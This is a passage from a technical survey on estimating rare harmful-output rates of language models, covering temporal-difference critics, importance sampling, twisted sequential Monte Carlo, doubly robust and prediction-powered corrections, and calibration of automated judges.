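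The best gap between the compared predictions can also be longer than one step. In a slower-moving chain of 40 states, a gap of about 30 steps gave the lowest error. LSTD becomes direct sampling as the gap grows without limit.

### What changes for text

A tester can start a language model from any partial response, including those the model rarely produces. The harder problem is that the model's state is the entire text so far. Because the model only appends tokens, two responses can never become the same text once they diverge. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and the model cannot move from one branch to another, which violates Cheng and Weare's second assumption. Even if the assumption held, their bound would be of little use, because the number of states $n$ grows exponentially with response length.

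Temporal-difference learning and counting harms give identical estimates on a tree with a separate value for every text. Suppose that 4 of 10,000 sampled responses open with "Sure" and that one of those 4 is the only harmful response in the sample. Temporal-difference learning gives "Sure" a value of 1/4 and the prompt a value of $4/10{,}000 \times 1/4$. The 4s cancel, leaving 1 in 10,000, which is also the result of counting harms. Counts cancel in the same way at every branch, and Cheikhi and Russo found identical estimates in simulations where paths met only at the end.

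A neural network shares data between texts because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. This can restore the advantage of temporal differences, but it also introduces bias. In the web page example, the shortcut fails if visitors from some versions are more likely to buy once they reach the checkout. For text, suppose that a critic gives the same value to every response that has reached "Step 1:". Ordinary chemistry questions produce 99% of these responses, and 0.1% of those lead to harm. Questions about weapons produce the other 1%, and 10% of those lead to harm. The shared value is about 0.2%, which is 50 times too low for the weapons questions. Temporal-difference learning carries that error back to the prediction at the prompt. Outcome training gets the same wrong value at "Step 1:", but it compares its prediction at the prompt directly with the outcomes, so that prediction can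 still be right.

A critic benefits from temporal differences only if it discards some of the text, but discarding too much makes it biased. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance these effects.

The theorem also limits how much sharing can help for a single prompt. If all the data are complete responses to one prompt, every path to every later state went through that prompt, so the ratio of errors is 1 and temporal-difference learning estimates the query risk no better than a count does. It can do better only with data from other prompts or from responses that the tester started partway through.

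### How small errors add up

The plug-in estimate has an exact error formula. Write $\hat C_t$ for the critic's output after $t$ tokens, and let the final value $\hat C_T$ be the true label $h$. Define the critic's one-step inconsistency as

$$\delta_t \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\hat C_{t+1}\,\big|\,x,y_{1:t}\big] - \hat C_t ,$$

which is zero everywhere for a perfect critic. For any response, the changes in the critic's output add up to the difference between the label and the first prediction:

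$$h - \hat C_0 \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat C_{t+1}-\hat C_t\big).$$

Averaging both sides over the tested model's responses gives

$$Q(x) - \hat C_0(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t\Big].$$

Averaging again, over prompts, gives the error in the reported harm rate. Inconsistencies cancel when their signs differ and add up when their signs are the same. If each prediction is $10^{-6}$ higher than the average prediction at the next token, the error over 1,000 tokens is $10^{-3}$, which is 100 times a harm rate of one in 100,000.

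Training is unlikely to remove an error this small, because it adds only about $10^{-12}$ per token to the squared loss. In the earlier phishing example, "Sure" has probability 0.0004 and raises the risk from 0.0001 to 0.2. The first token alone therefore changes even a perfect critic's output by a mean square of 0.000016, which is 16 million times larger.

The error can also come from a single partial response. If the critic gives "Sure" half its true value and is consistent everywhere else, the whole error comes from an inconsistency of 0.1 at a partial response that occurs 4 times in 10,000. A random check of the critic's consistency would almost always miss it.

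An outcome-trained critic has no such chain of errors, because training fits its prediction at the prompt directly to the labels. However, if the critic has a free constant term, minimizing the usual classification loss makes its average prediction on the training data equal to the harmful fraction of that data, so the plug-in estimate on those prompts equals the direct count. The critic can improve on the count only by generalizing correctly to prompts for which the tester has no labels.

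### The critic as a guide to sampling

A critic can also stand in for $C$ in the perfect, zero-variance proposal for importance sampling. The tester multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by the critic's value after that token, then rescales:

$$q(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1}) \;=\; \frac{\hat C(x,y_{1:t})\;\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}{Z(x,y_{1:t-1})},$$

where $Z(x,y_{1:t-1})$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible next tokens. The importance weight of a finished response works out as

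$$w(y) \;=\; \frac{Z(x)}{\hat C(x,y)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{Z(x,y_{1:t})}{\hat C(x,y_{1:t})}.$$

Each factor in the product divides the critic's average next value by its current value, and equals 1 if the two agree. The disagreements that bias the plug-in estimate make the weights uneven, but the average of the weighted harms is still correct as long as the critic never outputs zero on a path that can lead to harm.

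A two-token example shows how this can still mislead. The model's first token is A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. The second token is harmful with probability $10^{-4}$ after A and $10^{-2}$ after B. The query risk is $0.99\times10^{-4} + 0.01\times10^{-2} = 0.000199$, and B accounts for about half of it.

Suppose the critic gives B the same value as A but is exact about the second token. The proposal then starts with B only 1% of the time and always ends in harm. Each response that starts with A has a weight of 0.0001, and each that starts with B has a weight of 0.01. The expected weight is 0.000199, which is the true probability of harm, so the estimate is unbiased. But a sample of 50 responses contains no B about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} = 0.605$). In that case the estimate is 0.0001, about half the true value, and its estimated standard error is zero because all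 50 weights are identical. If the sample contains exactly one B, the estimate is 0.0003, about 50% too high.

Drawing more samples solves this problem. With this critic, about 2,450 samples give a relative standard error of 10%, while direct sampling needs about 500,000, so even a critic this poor makes sampling about 200 times more efficient. The plug-in estimate from the same critic stays at 0.0001 however many times the tester runs it. An exact critic would make the proposal open with B half the time and give every response a weight of 0.000199.

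*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns the critic and the proposal together. After every step, the method updates the critic by temporal differences, then uses it to shift the simulator's randomness towards failure. It keeps the proposal's probabilities above a minimum value so that the importance weights stay bounded. In the tabular setting, where each state has its own entry, the paper proves that the critic converges to the true failure probabilities and the proposal converges to the one with zero variance.

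They tested the method on a small grid world where an agent fails if it gets stuck or enters moving lava, which happens about 4 times in 1,000. It reached a stable estimate after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for direct sampling. The reduction in simulated steps was smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884, because its episodes were longer. The reported figure is the critic's own value, a plug-in estimate that is reliable here because the critic doesn't need to generalize on such a small grid. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, use their failure predictor only to choose the starting conditions.

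Another option is to train the proposal itself by reinforcement learning. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) shows that finding the best sampler for rare paths is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the logarithm of each path's weight. A yes-or-no event gives failed paths a weight of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with a penalty that grows with the distance from success, so this approach also needs a graded score.

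### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo combines a guided proposal with the copying and discarding used in splitting. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapt it to text with learned guides called twist functions. A twist function $\psi_t$ assigns a positive number to each partial response of length $t$. When the target is harmful text, the best choice is $C$ multiplied by any constant, so a twist is a critic that only has to get ratios right. Starting with $\psi_0 = 1$ and $K$ empty responses, the method works as follows:

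1. Draw one more token for each response from a proposal $q$.
2. Give each response the weight $\dfrac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}\cdot\dfrac{\psi_t(x,y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x,y_{1:t-1})}$, using the harm label in place of $\psi_t$ at the last token.
3. Record the average of the $K$ weights.
4. Draw $K$ responses from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and return to step 1.
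5. After the last token, multiply the recorded averages to get the estimated query risk.

The estimate is unbiased for any positive twists, given coverage. Each twist value multiplies the weight at one step and divides the weight at the next, so the twists cancel and only the true label remains. A bad twist wastes samples by discarding partial responses that would have led to harm.

The simplest proposal is the tested model itself but, as with the weighted ensemble, copying cannot create a rare opening that the model has not sampled. Zhao and colleagues prove that multiplying the model's token probabilities by the twists gives the proposal whose one-step weights vary least. This is the same construction as in the previous subsection. They design the network to compute the twists for all possible next tokens with little enough compute to make sampling from this proposal practical.

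#### Training the twists

Zhao and colleagues train the twists with a contrastive update, which raises the twist on the beginnings of harmful responses and lowers it on the partial responses that the current twists make more likely, until the two groups have the same distribution. This minimizes a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalizes missing any kind of target text. If genuine harmful samples are too scarce, the method uses its own samples, weighted by the true label or score.

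They compared this with training on one-step agreement, as in temporal-difference learning, with training on final outcomes, and with SIXO, which trains a classifier to tell target text from ordinary text. The tasks were generating toxic stories with TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters; generating one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium; and infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens that lead into a given ending. The table shows the divergence of each resulting proposal from the target distribution, and lower is better.

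| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| One-step agreement | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Final outcomes | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |

Training on one-step agreement worked better than training on final outcomes on two tasks and about equally well on reviews. The required number of samples grows roughly as the exponential of this divergence, so the better method needs about 4 samples instead of 7 for toxic stories, a negligible difference, but about 3 million instead of 400 million for infilling. The comparison used small models and short texts, and its toxic-story target was the classifier's graded probability of toxicity, which gives a smoother training signal than a yes-or-no label.

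#### Two-sided bounds

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most runs, as in the two-token tree, so Zhao and colleagues bound the logarithm of the query risk from both sides. The average logarithm of the estimate over repeated runs is never above the true logarithm, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the tester needs one harmful response that the tested model itself produced. The tester keeps that response through every round of copying and runs the other $K-1$ as usual. The average logarithm of the estimate is then never below the true logarithm. Both bounds approach the true logarithm as $K$ grows.

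With $K=1$ in the two-token tree, the poor critic gives a lower bound of 0.000105 and an upper bound of 0.00101. The true value is 0.000199. The upper bound is high because half of the genuine harmful responses start with B and have very large weights. A tester who sees this wide gap has reason to suspect that most guided samples miss a harmful branch. The upper bound requires a genuine harmful response, which takes many direct samples to find when harm is rare.

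Zhao and colleagues applied the bounds to stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such story by sampling directly from the model could take hundreds of thousands of samples. Importance sampling with the unmodified model as its proposal generally found none. Copying with learned twists brought the bounds close together, but only for large $K$. The twisted proposal did the same with a $K$ orders of magnitude smaller. Adding copying to it made no visible difference, because the proposal already used the critic's information.

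#### How accurate the critic must be

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that sequential Monte Carlo can approximate the target distribution in time polynomial in the response length, $T$ tokens, if the critic's one-step error is at most of order $1/T$. The paper also proves that avoiding exponential time requires a small one-step error. The threshold is near $1/T$ because errors compound. Over 1,000 tokens, an error factor of 1.001 per token grows to 2.7, while a factor of 1.01 grows to about 21,000. Guiding a single response token by token, without comparing it with others, cannot get arbitrarily close to the target distribution unless the critic is perfect.

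#### Later work and independent tests

*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies twists to generating text that must have certain properties. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train a proposal alongside the model to keep finding bad outputs as they become rarer. They tested this on two-token completions of "This man is a", where they could calculate the total probability of offensive outputs exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then made little progress, whereas the version with a learned proposal kept reducing it. In limited tests, a target defined by a hard threshold worked less well. They suspect this is because it gives no training signal when no sample passes the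 threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo against their weighted ensemble. On a toxic-story prompt with a reference rate of 0.0000124, the twisted method's estimates averaged 0.0000137 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.000043, more than three times the reference rate, and 12.5% of the runs returned zero. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would return zero 84% of the time, but its standard deviation would be lower, at 0.000029. The twisted method's was higher because it occasionally produced very large estimates. Its average was close to the reference rate, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the reference rate rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

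The method did worse on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples. For a disinformation prompt with a reference query risk of 2.6%, its estimates averaged 1.2% over five runs, and only 1.6% of its samples were harmful, a lower rate than direct sampling would have given. For a prompt about illegal goods with a query risk of 1 in 400, all five runs returned zero, although a direct sample of that size has a 92% chance of containing at least one harmful output. The budget was probably too small to train useful twists, since they can learn only from the harmful text that the sampler finds.

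A trained guide is also specific to one definition of harm. Liu and colleagues trained the twists for stories with a toxicity score above 5, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of scores above 3. The estimate had an error of 7.5% for scores above 5, but was 61% too low for scores above 3. Better training would not fix this, because a perfect proposal for the original definition never produces responses that score between 3 and 5.

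## Theory of correcting a biased critic or judge with trusted labels

A plug-in estimate keeps the average error of its critic or judge, no matter how many responses it covers. The tester can measure that error with trusted labels, usually from people, and subtract it. These labels are expensive and are often for responses from an earlier version of the model.

### Doubly robust estimates for whole responses

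Suppose people have labelled $n$ responses from an older model $q$, and a tester wants the harm rate of a new model $\pi$. The tester also has a predictor $g(x,y)$, such as an automated judge, that can score any finished response cheaply. The doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat R \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w_i\,\big(h_i - g(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

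The first sum, over $N$ unlabelled responses from the new model, is the plug-in estimate. The second averages the residuals, $h_i - g(x_i,y_i)$, over the labelled responses from the older model, after multiplying each by $\hat w_i$, the tester's value for the importance weight $w_i = \pi(y_i\mid x_i)/q(y_i\mid x_i)$. If the predictor always outputs zero, the formula reduces to ordinary importance sampling.

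Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, analysed this kind of estimate for single decisions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. For text, the whole response is the decision. Given coverage, and with prompts from the same distribution in both sets, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - R \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g-h] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\hat w\,(g-h)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\hat w}{w}\Big)(g-h)\Big].$$

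The last step uses the importance-sampling identity that an average over $\pi$ equals an average over $q$ with weights $w$. The bias is therefore an average product of two errors, one in the weights and one in the predictor. It is zero if either error is zero, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust". A tester who has both models' token probabilities can compute the weights exactly, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictor is.

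The product of two modest errors can be large relative to the harm rate when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.0001, the predictor's average is 0.0005, and every weight is 10% too low. The bias of the estimate that combines the weights and the predictor is $0.1 \times 0.0004 = 0.00004$, or 40% of the true rate. Importance sampling with the same weights and no predictor would be only 10% too low. As Dudík and colleagues point out, neither method has the smaller bias in every case. Adding a predictor reduces the bias here only if its average error is smaller than the harm rate.

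For common events, experiments agree well with the theory. On nine classification datasets, Dudík and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate had a large bias. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate had none, and the doubly robust estimate varied less. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a classifier prefers one language model's film reviews to another's, which is 68.1% of the time. With both a wrong predictor and wrong probabilities for the older model, the error was large and barely fell beyond 800 labelled pairs. Correcting either one reduced the error substantially.

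If the labelled responses come from the tested model itself, every weight is 1 and the estimate is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. PPI needs no token probabilities, but it assumes that the predictor makes the same average error on the labelled and unlabelled responses. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that when these averages differ, the bias equals the difference. For example, if a judge flags 0.10% of the older model's harmless responses and 0.15% of the new model's, PPI with labels from the older model's responses overstates the new model's harm rate by about 0.0005, which is five times the rate itself if that rate is 0.0001.

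### Correcting a critic token by token

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the correction at every step of a decision process, which allows it to use a critic's scores for partial responses. Let $\hat C_t$ be the critic's output after $t$ tokens. Here $\hat C_T$ is its score for the finished response, which may differ from the label $h$. Let $\bar C_t$ be the average of the critic's outputs over all possible next tokens, weighted by the tested model's probabilities. For one labelled response, the estimate starts at the end with $D_T = h$ and works backwards:

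$$D_{t-1} \;=\; \bar C_{t-1} \;+\; \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}\,\big(D_t - \hat C_t\big).$$

The final result, $D_0$, is an unbiased estimate of the query risk if the token probabilities are exact. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give a version without the recursion. For text it becomes

$$D_0 \;=\; \bar C_0 \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_{1:t}\,\big(\bar C_t - \hat C_t\big) \;+\; w_{1:T}\,\big(h - \hat C_T\big),$$

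where $w_{1:t}$ is the product of the first $t$ probability ratios.

The difference $\bar C_t - \hat C_t$ is the critic's one-step inconsistency, which the previous section called $\delta_t$. These inconsistencies add up to the error of the plug-in estimate. The formula computes them on sampled responses and adds them back, using only the critic and the token probabilities. The label appears only in the last term, where it corrects the score of the finished text.

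The two-token example from the previous section shows how much this can help. The query risk there is 0.000199. The critic gives both openings a value of 0.0001, but B, which has a probability of 1%, has a true value of 0.01. If the tester samples from a proposal that opens with B half the time, a response that starts with A gives an estimate of 0.0001. One that starts with B has a weight of 0.02 and an inconsistency of 0.0099, so it gives $0.0001 + 0.02\times0.0099 = 0.000298$. The average of the two is exactly 0.000199, and 25 responses are enough for a relative standard error of 10%. Sampling from the tested model with the same correction would take about 2,450 responses, because B would rarely appear.

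Real critics also make mistakes late in the response. In Jiang and Li's variance formula, the effect of an error at token $t$ grows with the square of the accumulated weight, so long responses remain difficult. They also prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate for tree-shaped problems with a single score at the end, such as text generation. A doubly robust estimate with a perfect critic reaches that limit. For text, the chosen token fully determines the next state, so a perfect critic would remove all the variance from the model's random choice of tokens, leaving only the variance from differences in query risk between prompts and from inconsistency in the labels.

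Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance in another way, by self-normalising the weights at each step. This biases the estimate towards the harm rate of the model that produced the data. With a single labelled response, every rescaled weight equals 1, and the estimate is on average that model's harm rate. If the labelled responses come from a jailbroken model, a small sample will therefore give a rate that is far too high.

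These results also require the tester to train the predictor and correct it on different labels. A flexible predictor can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so its residuals on those labels will be close to zero even if it makes large errors elsewhere. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the data in two, training a predictor on each half, correcting it with the other half, and averaging the results, so that every label contributes to the correction.

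### When the weights are nearly all zero

On long responses, most importance weights are close to zero and a few are very large. Xiang and colleagues prove that the doubly robust correction can then have almost no effect. If no residual is larger than $c$ and the average weight in the sample is $a$, the correction cannot exceed $ca$. For example, suppose a judge is off by 5 percentage points on average and the largest possible residual is 1. If the average weight is 0.01, the correction can remove at most 1 point of that error. The correction also has high variance, because a sample occasionally contains a huge weight. Their proof of high variance assumes that all residuals have the same sign. This assumption fails for harm labels, because the residual is positive for a harmful response scored below 1 and negative for a harmless response scored above 0.

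Their alternative, OTROPE, replaces probability ratios with similarity of meaning. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors.
2. An optimal transport calculation gives each labelled response a weight, so that the weighted set resembles the new model's unlabelled responses as closely as possible. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
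3. The weighted residuals of the labelled responses correct the plug-in estimate.

Without the smoothing that speeds up the calculation, the second step amounts to matching each unlabelled response to its nearest labelled one. A labelled response that is nearest to 3% of the new model's responses gets a weight of 0.03. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works for models available only through an API.

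Xiang and colleagues tested it on win rates, meaning how often people prefer a model's response to an opponent's. They used two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena, with an ensemble of small language models as the predictor. The table shows the mean absolute error of the estimated win rate when they combined the ensemble's judgments using learned weights.

| Method | Mix of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
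|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| PPI | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

For the mixed target with 1,600 labels, combining the plug-in estimate with the reweighted labels gave an error of 0.071, compared with 0.256 for the plug-in estimate alone and 0.258 for the reweighted labels alone. The advantage over other methods was less consistent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten runs, which is larger than its lead. With simple word counts in place of the embedding model, the doubly robust estimate tied with OTROPE in one of four comparisons and beat it in another. The doubly robust method was also at a disadvantage because it had to use weights from a classifier instead of exact token probabilities.

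These experiments did not test rare harms. Even the smallest error in the table, 0.010, is a hundred times a harm rate of 0.0001. The theory also assumes that the predictor's error changes smoothly with meaning, but a working recipe for a poison and the same recipe with one wrong ingredient could have nearly identical embeddings and different harm labels. At the proven rate of convergence, halving the matching error takes about a thousand times as many labels if the embeddings vary in ten independent directions. And if none of the labelled responses is harmful, we cannot learn how common harm is by reweighting them.

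### What rarity does to the correction

A shortage of harmful labels is a problem even when the labels come from the tested model and all the weights are 1. With a true harm rate of 0.0001, a set of 1,000 trusted labels contains no harm about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1000} = 0.905$). Every residual is then minus the predictor's score, and the corrected estimate becomes

$$\text{average of } g \text{ on the unlabelled responses} \;-\; \text{average of } g \text{ on the labelled responses}.$$

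If a critic gives fairly even scores, the two averages are almost equal and the estimate is close to zero. The correction cancels the critic's average whether that average was 50 times too high or exactly right. In the remaining 10% of cases, the labels usually include one harmful output, which adds 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true rate.

The results are more erratic with a yes-or-no judge. Suppose that a million responses include 100 harmful ones, and that the judge flags 90 of those plus 1,000 harmless responses. Its plug-in estimate is 0.00109. Among 1,000 labelled responses with no harm, the number of false alarms determines the corrected estimate:

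- With no false alarms (37% of the time), the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.00109, about 11 times too high.
- With one false alarm (also 37%), the estimate is 0.00009, which is nearly right by luck.
- With two or more (26%), the estimate is negative.

Plain PPI with this judge is worse than ignoring the judge. The judge's label differs from the human label on about one response in a thousand, so the variance of the residuals is about 0.001. The variance of the human labels is 0.0001. PPI therefore needs about ten times as many human labels as a simple count for the same precision.

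A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by multiplying the judge's scores by a coefficient that minimizes the estimate's variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the best coefficient, which is 0.083 for this judge. With a coefficient this small, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many cases humans labeled harmful. If they labeled none harmful, the coefficient calculated from the data and the estimate are both zero. Even with the ideal coefficient and unlimited judge scores, the judge reduces the variance by only 7%, according to a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026).

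Similar methods help much more with common events. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy on different kinds of question, using trusted labels for a random subset and cheap signals, such as judge scores, for every question. On eight benchmarks, the signals made the estimates 2.7 to 11 times as efficient. If the labelled subset is small, the theoretical gain is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the signals explain. The judge in the rare-harm example explains 7% of the variation, so the gain is only 1.08.

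### Choosing which responses to label

Random selection spends nearly all the labels on harmless responses that the predictor already scores correctly. The tester can instead use the critic or judge to decide which responses people should label. Each of $N$ responses from the tested model gets a labelling probability $a_i$, which is higher where harm looks more likely. The estimate divides each residual by that probability:

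$$\hat R \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,g_i + \frac{L_i}{a_i}\,(h_i - g_i)\Big],$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if people label response $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is Dudík and colleagues' estimate with "label this response" as the action. The tester sets the probabilities, so the weights are exact and the estimate is unbiased for any predictor. Coverage here means that every response that could be harmful must have some chance of getting a label.

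In a million responses, the same judge flags 1,090, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. People label all the flagged responses, plus 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. The other 10 harmful responses are among the 998,910 unflagged ones, so 99% of the time the random 1,000 include none of them. The estimate is then 0.00009, which is 10% below the true rate of 0.0001. If the same 2,090 labels went to responses chosen at random from the full million, people would find no harm 81% of the time.

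The estimate is much further off in the remaining 1% of cases, when one missed harm appears in the random sample. That harm counts as about 999 responses, so the estimate jumps to 0.00109. In Dudík and colleagues' variance formula, labelling adds $(1-a_i)/a_i$ times the squared residual for each response. A harm that the judge catches adds nothing, because people are certain to label it, while each missed harm adds about 998. The ten missed harms therefore produce all of the labelling variance, and the relative standard error is 100% even though the estimate is usually only 10% off.

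For a critic with graded scores, the variance is lowest when the labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the residual. If the critic is well calibrated and its scores are small, that size is about the square root of the score. A response with a score of 0.01 should therefore be ten times as likely to get a label as one with a score of 0.0001. Uesato and colleagues derived the same square-root rule for choosing prompts.

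With guided labelling, the estimate depends on how much of the harm the critic can recognize. If the judge caught only half of the harms, the usual estimate would be half the true rate, and the labels would rarely reveal the error. For instance, a judge that can't read a particular language might miss every harm in that language. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged responses can reveal such a gap, but it takes many labels. If 1,000 sampled responses are all harmless, the rule of three implies only that fewer than 0.3% of unflagged responses are harmful, a limit 30 times the true total rate. Lowering that limit to 0.001% would take about 300,000 labels with no harm found.

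### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

Another approach is to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then work backwards from the rate it reports. Sensitivity, $s$, is the probability that the judge flags a harmful response. Specificity, $c$, is the probability that it passes a harmless one. The share of responses that the judge flags, or apparent rate, is

$$R_{\text{app}} \;=\; sR + (1-c)(1-R).$$

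The judge in the example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. At a true rate of $10^{-4}$, correct flags contribute $0.9\times10^{-4}$ to the apparent rate and false alarms contribute $0.001\times0.9999$, for a total of $1.09\times10^{-3}$. This is about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms. This judge overstates any harm rate below about 1%.

Solving the equation for $R$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

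$$\hat R \;=\; \frac{R_{\text{app}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to language model judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human labels. Its main advantage over PPI is that the labelled responses need not have the same harm rate as the tested model's responses. A tester can measure sensitivity on a few hundred harmful examples from other sources, as long as the judge misses them at the same rate as it misses the tested model's harmful responses.

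For rare harms, the correction subtracts a false-alarm rate from an apparent rate that is nearly equal to it, 0.001 from 0.00109 in the example. If the tester estimates specificity as 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected harm rate is 0.00066, more than six times the true rate. If the estimate is 99.85%, the corrected rate is negative. Errors in sensitivity matter far less. In a related estimator, Shen and colleagues find that equal errors in sensitivity and the false-alarm rate have effects in the ratio $R:(1-R)$. At a harm rate of $R = 0.0001$, an error in the false-alarm rate matters about 10,000 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

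Measuring a judge's specificity precisely enough to correct its estimate can take more human labels than measuring the harm rate directly. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a relative standard error of 10% would take about 12 million human labels on harmless responses, even with unlimited judge labels, while a direct count takes one million. They also suggest how to divide a fixed number of human labels between harmless and harmful responses, and for this judge their rule gives a ratio of 92 to 1. With 10,000 labels divided that way, the standard error is still 3.5 times the true harm rate.

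They derive a condition for when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. At a harm rate of 0.0001 and a sensitivity of 90%, the condition requires a specificity above about 99.993%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, even for win rates, which are far higher than 0.0001. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

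### Instability and alternatives

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, $s+c-1$, is Youden's $J$, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Fiedler shows that errors in the calibration grow in proportion to $1/J$, which is especially harmful when a tester calibrates a judge once and uses the result to compare several models.

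In one experiment, two judges graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. When both models shared one calibration, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points below Qwen with the first judge and 22 points below with the second, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. This happened because judge quality differed between the two models' answers. The first judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating separately for each model gave intervals more than 90 points wide. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher, but it overestimated the difference at about 14 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

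Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and treating a low value as a warning. When harm is rare, though, the correction can need millions of labels even if $J$ is high, as it does for the judge in the running example, whose $J$ is 0.899. Using one calibration to compare two models is also risky when harm is rare. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.10% on one model and 0.15% on the other, the correction creates a false difference of about 0.0006 between their estimated harm rates, which is six times a harm rate of 0.0001.

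Shen and colleagues instead use constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the harm rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together, keeping the judge's two rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a small bias but lowers the variance. They tested the method on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best competing methods. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

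The plausible ranges are too wide to help much with very rare harms. Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find no harm and one false alarm. With the 75% ranges that Shen and colleagues use, the false-alarm rate could be from about 0.06% to 0.36%, and the sensitivity from 12.5% to 87.5%. An apparent rate of 0.109% is then compatible with any harm rate from zero to about 0.4%.

Having people check the judge's flags, as in guided labelling, avoids the need to estimate specificity. It also limits the effect of their mistakes. Suppose they wrongly call 1% of harmless responses harmful. Labelling a random sample would then give a rate of about 0.01, a hundred times too high. Among the judge's 1,000 false alarms, the same error rate would add only about 10 false harms to the 90 real ones. People may err more often on such borderline text, however. The random check of 1,000 unflagged responses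 would also produce about 10 false harms, each representing 999 responses, so a tester would need a second opinion on every harm found there.

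## Experiments where the true failure rate was known

An estimate of a rare failure rate can be far too low and still have a small standard error. The surest way to detect such an underestimate is to compare it with the true rate. Researchers do this by choosing a system that takes little compute to run, measuring its failure rate directly over millions or billions of trials, and then allowing each estimator only a small fraction of that number. The number of trials needed to measure the true rate has limited these experiments to simulated robots and small language models, and to failure rates above about one in a billion.

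### A predictor that only chooses the tests

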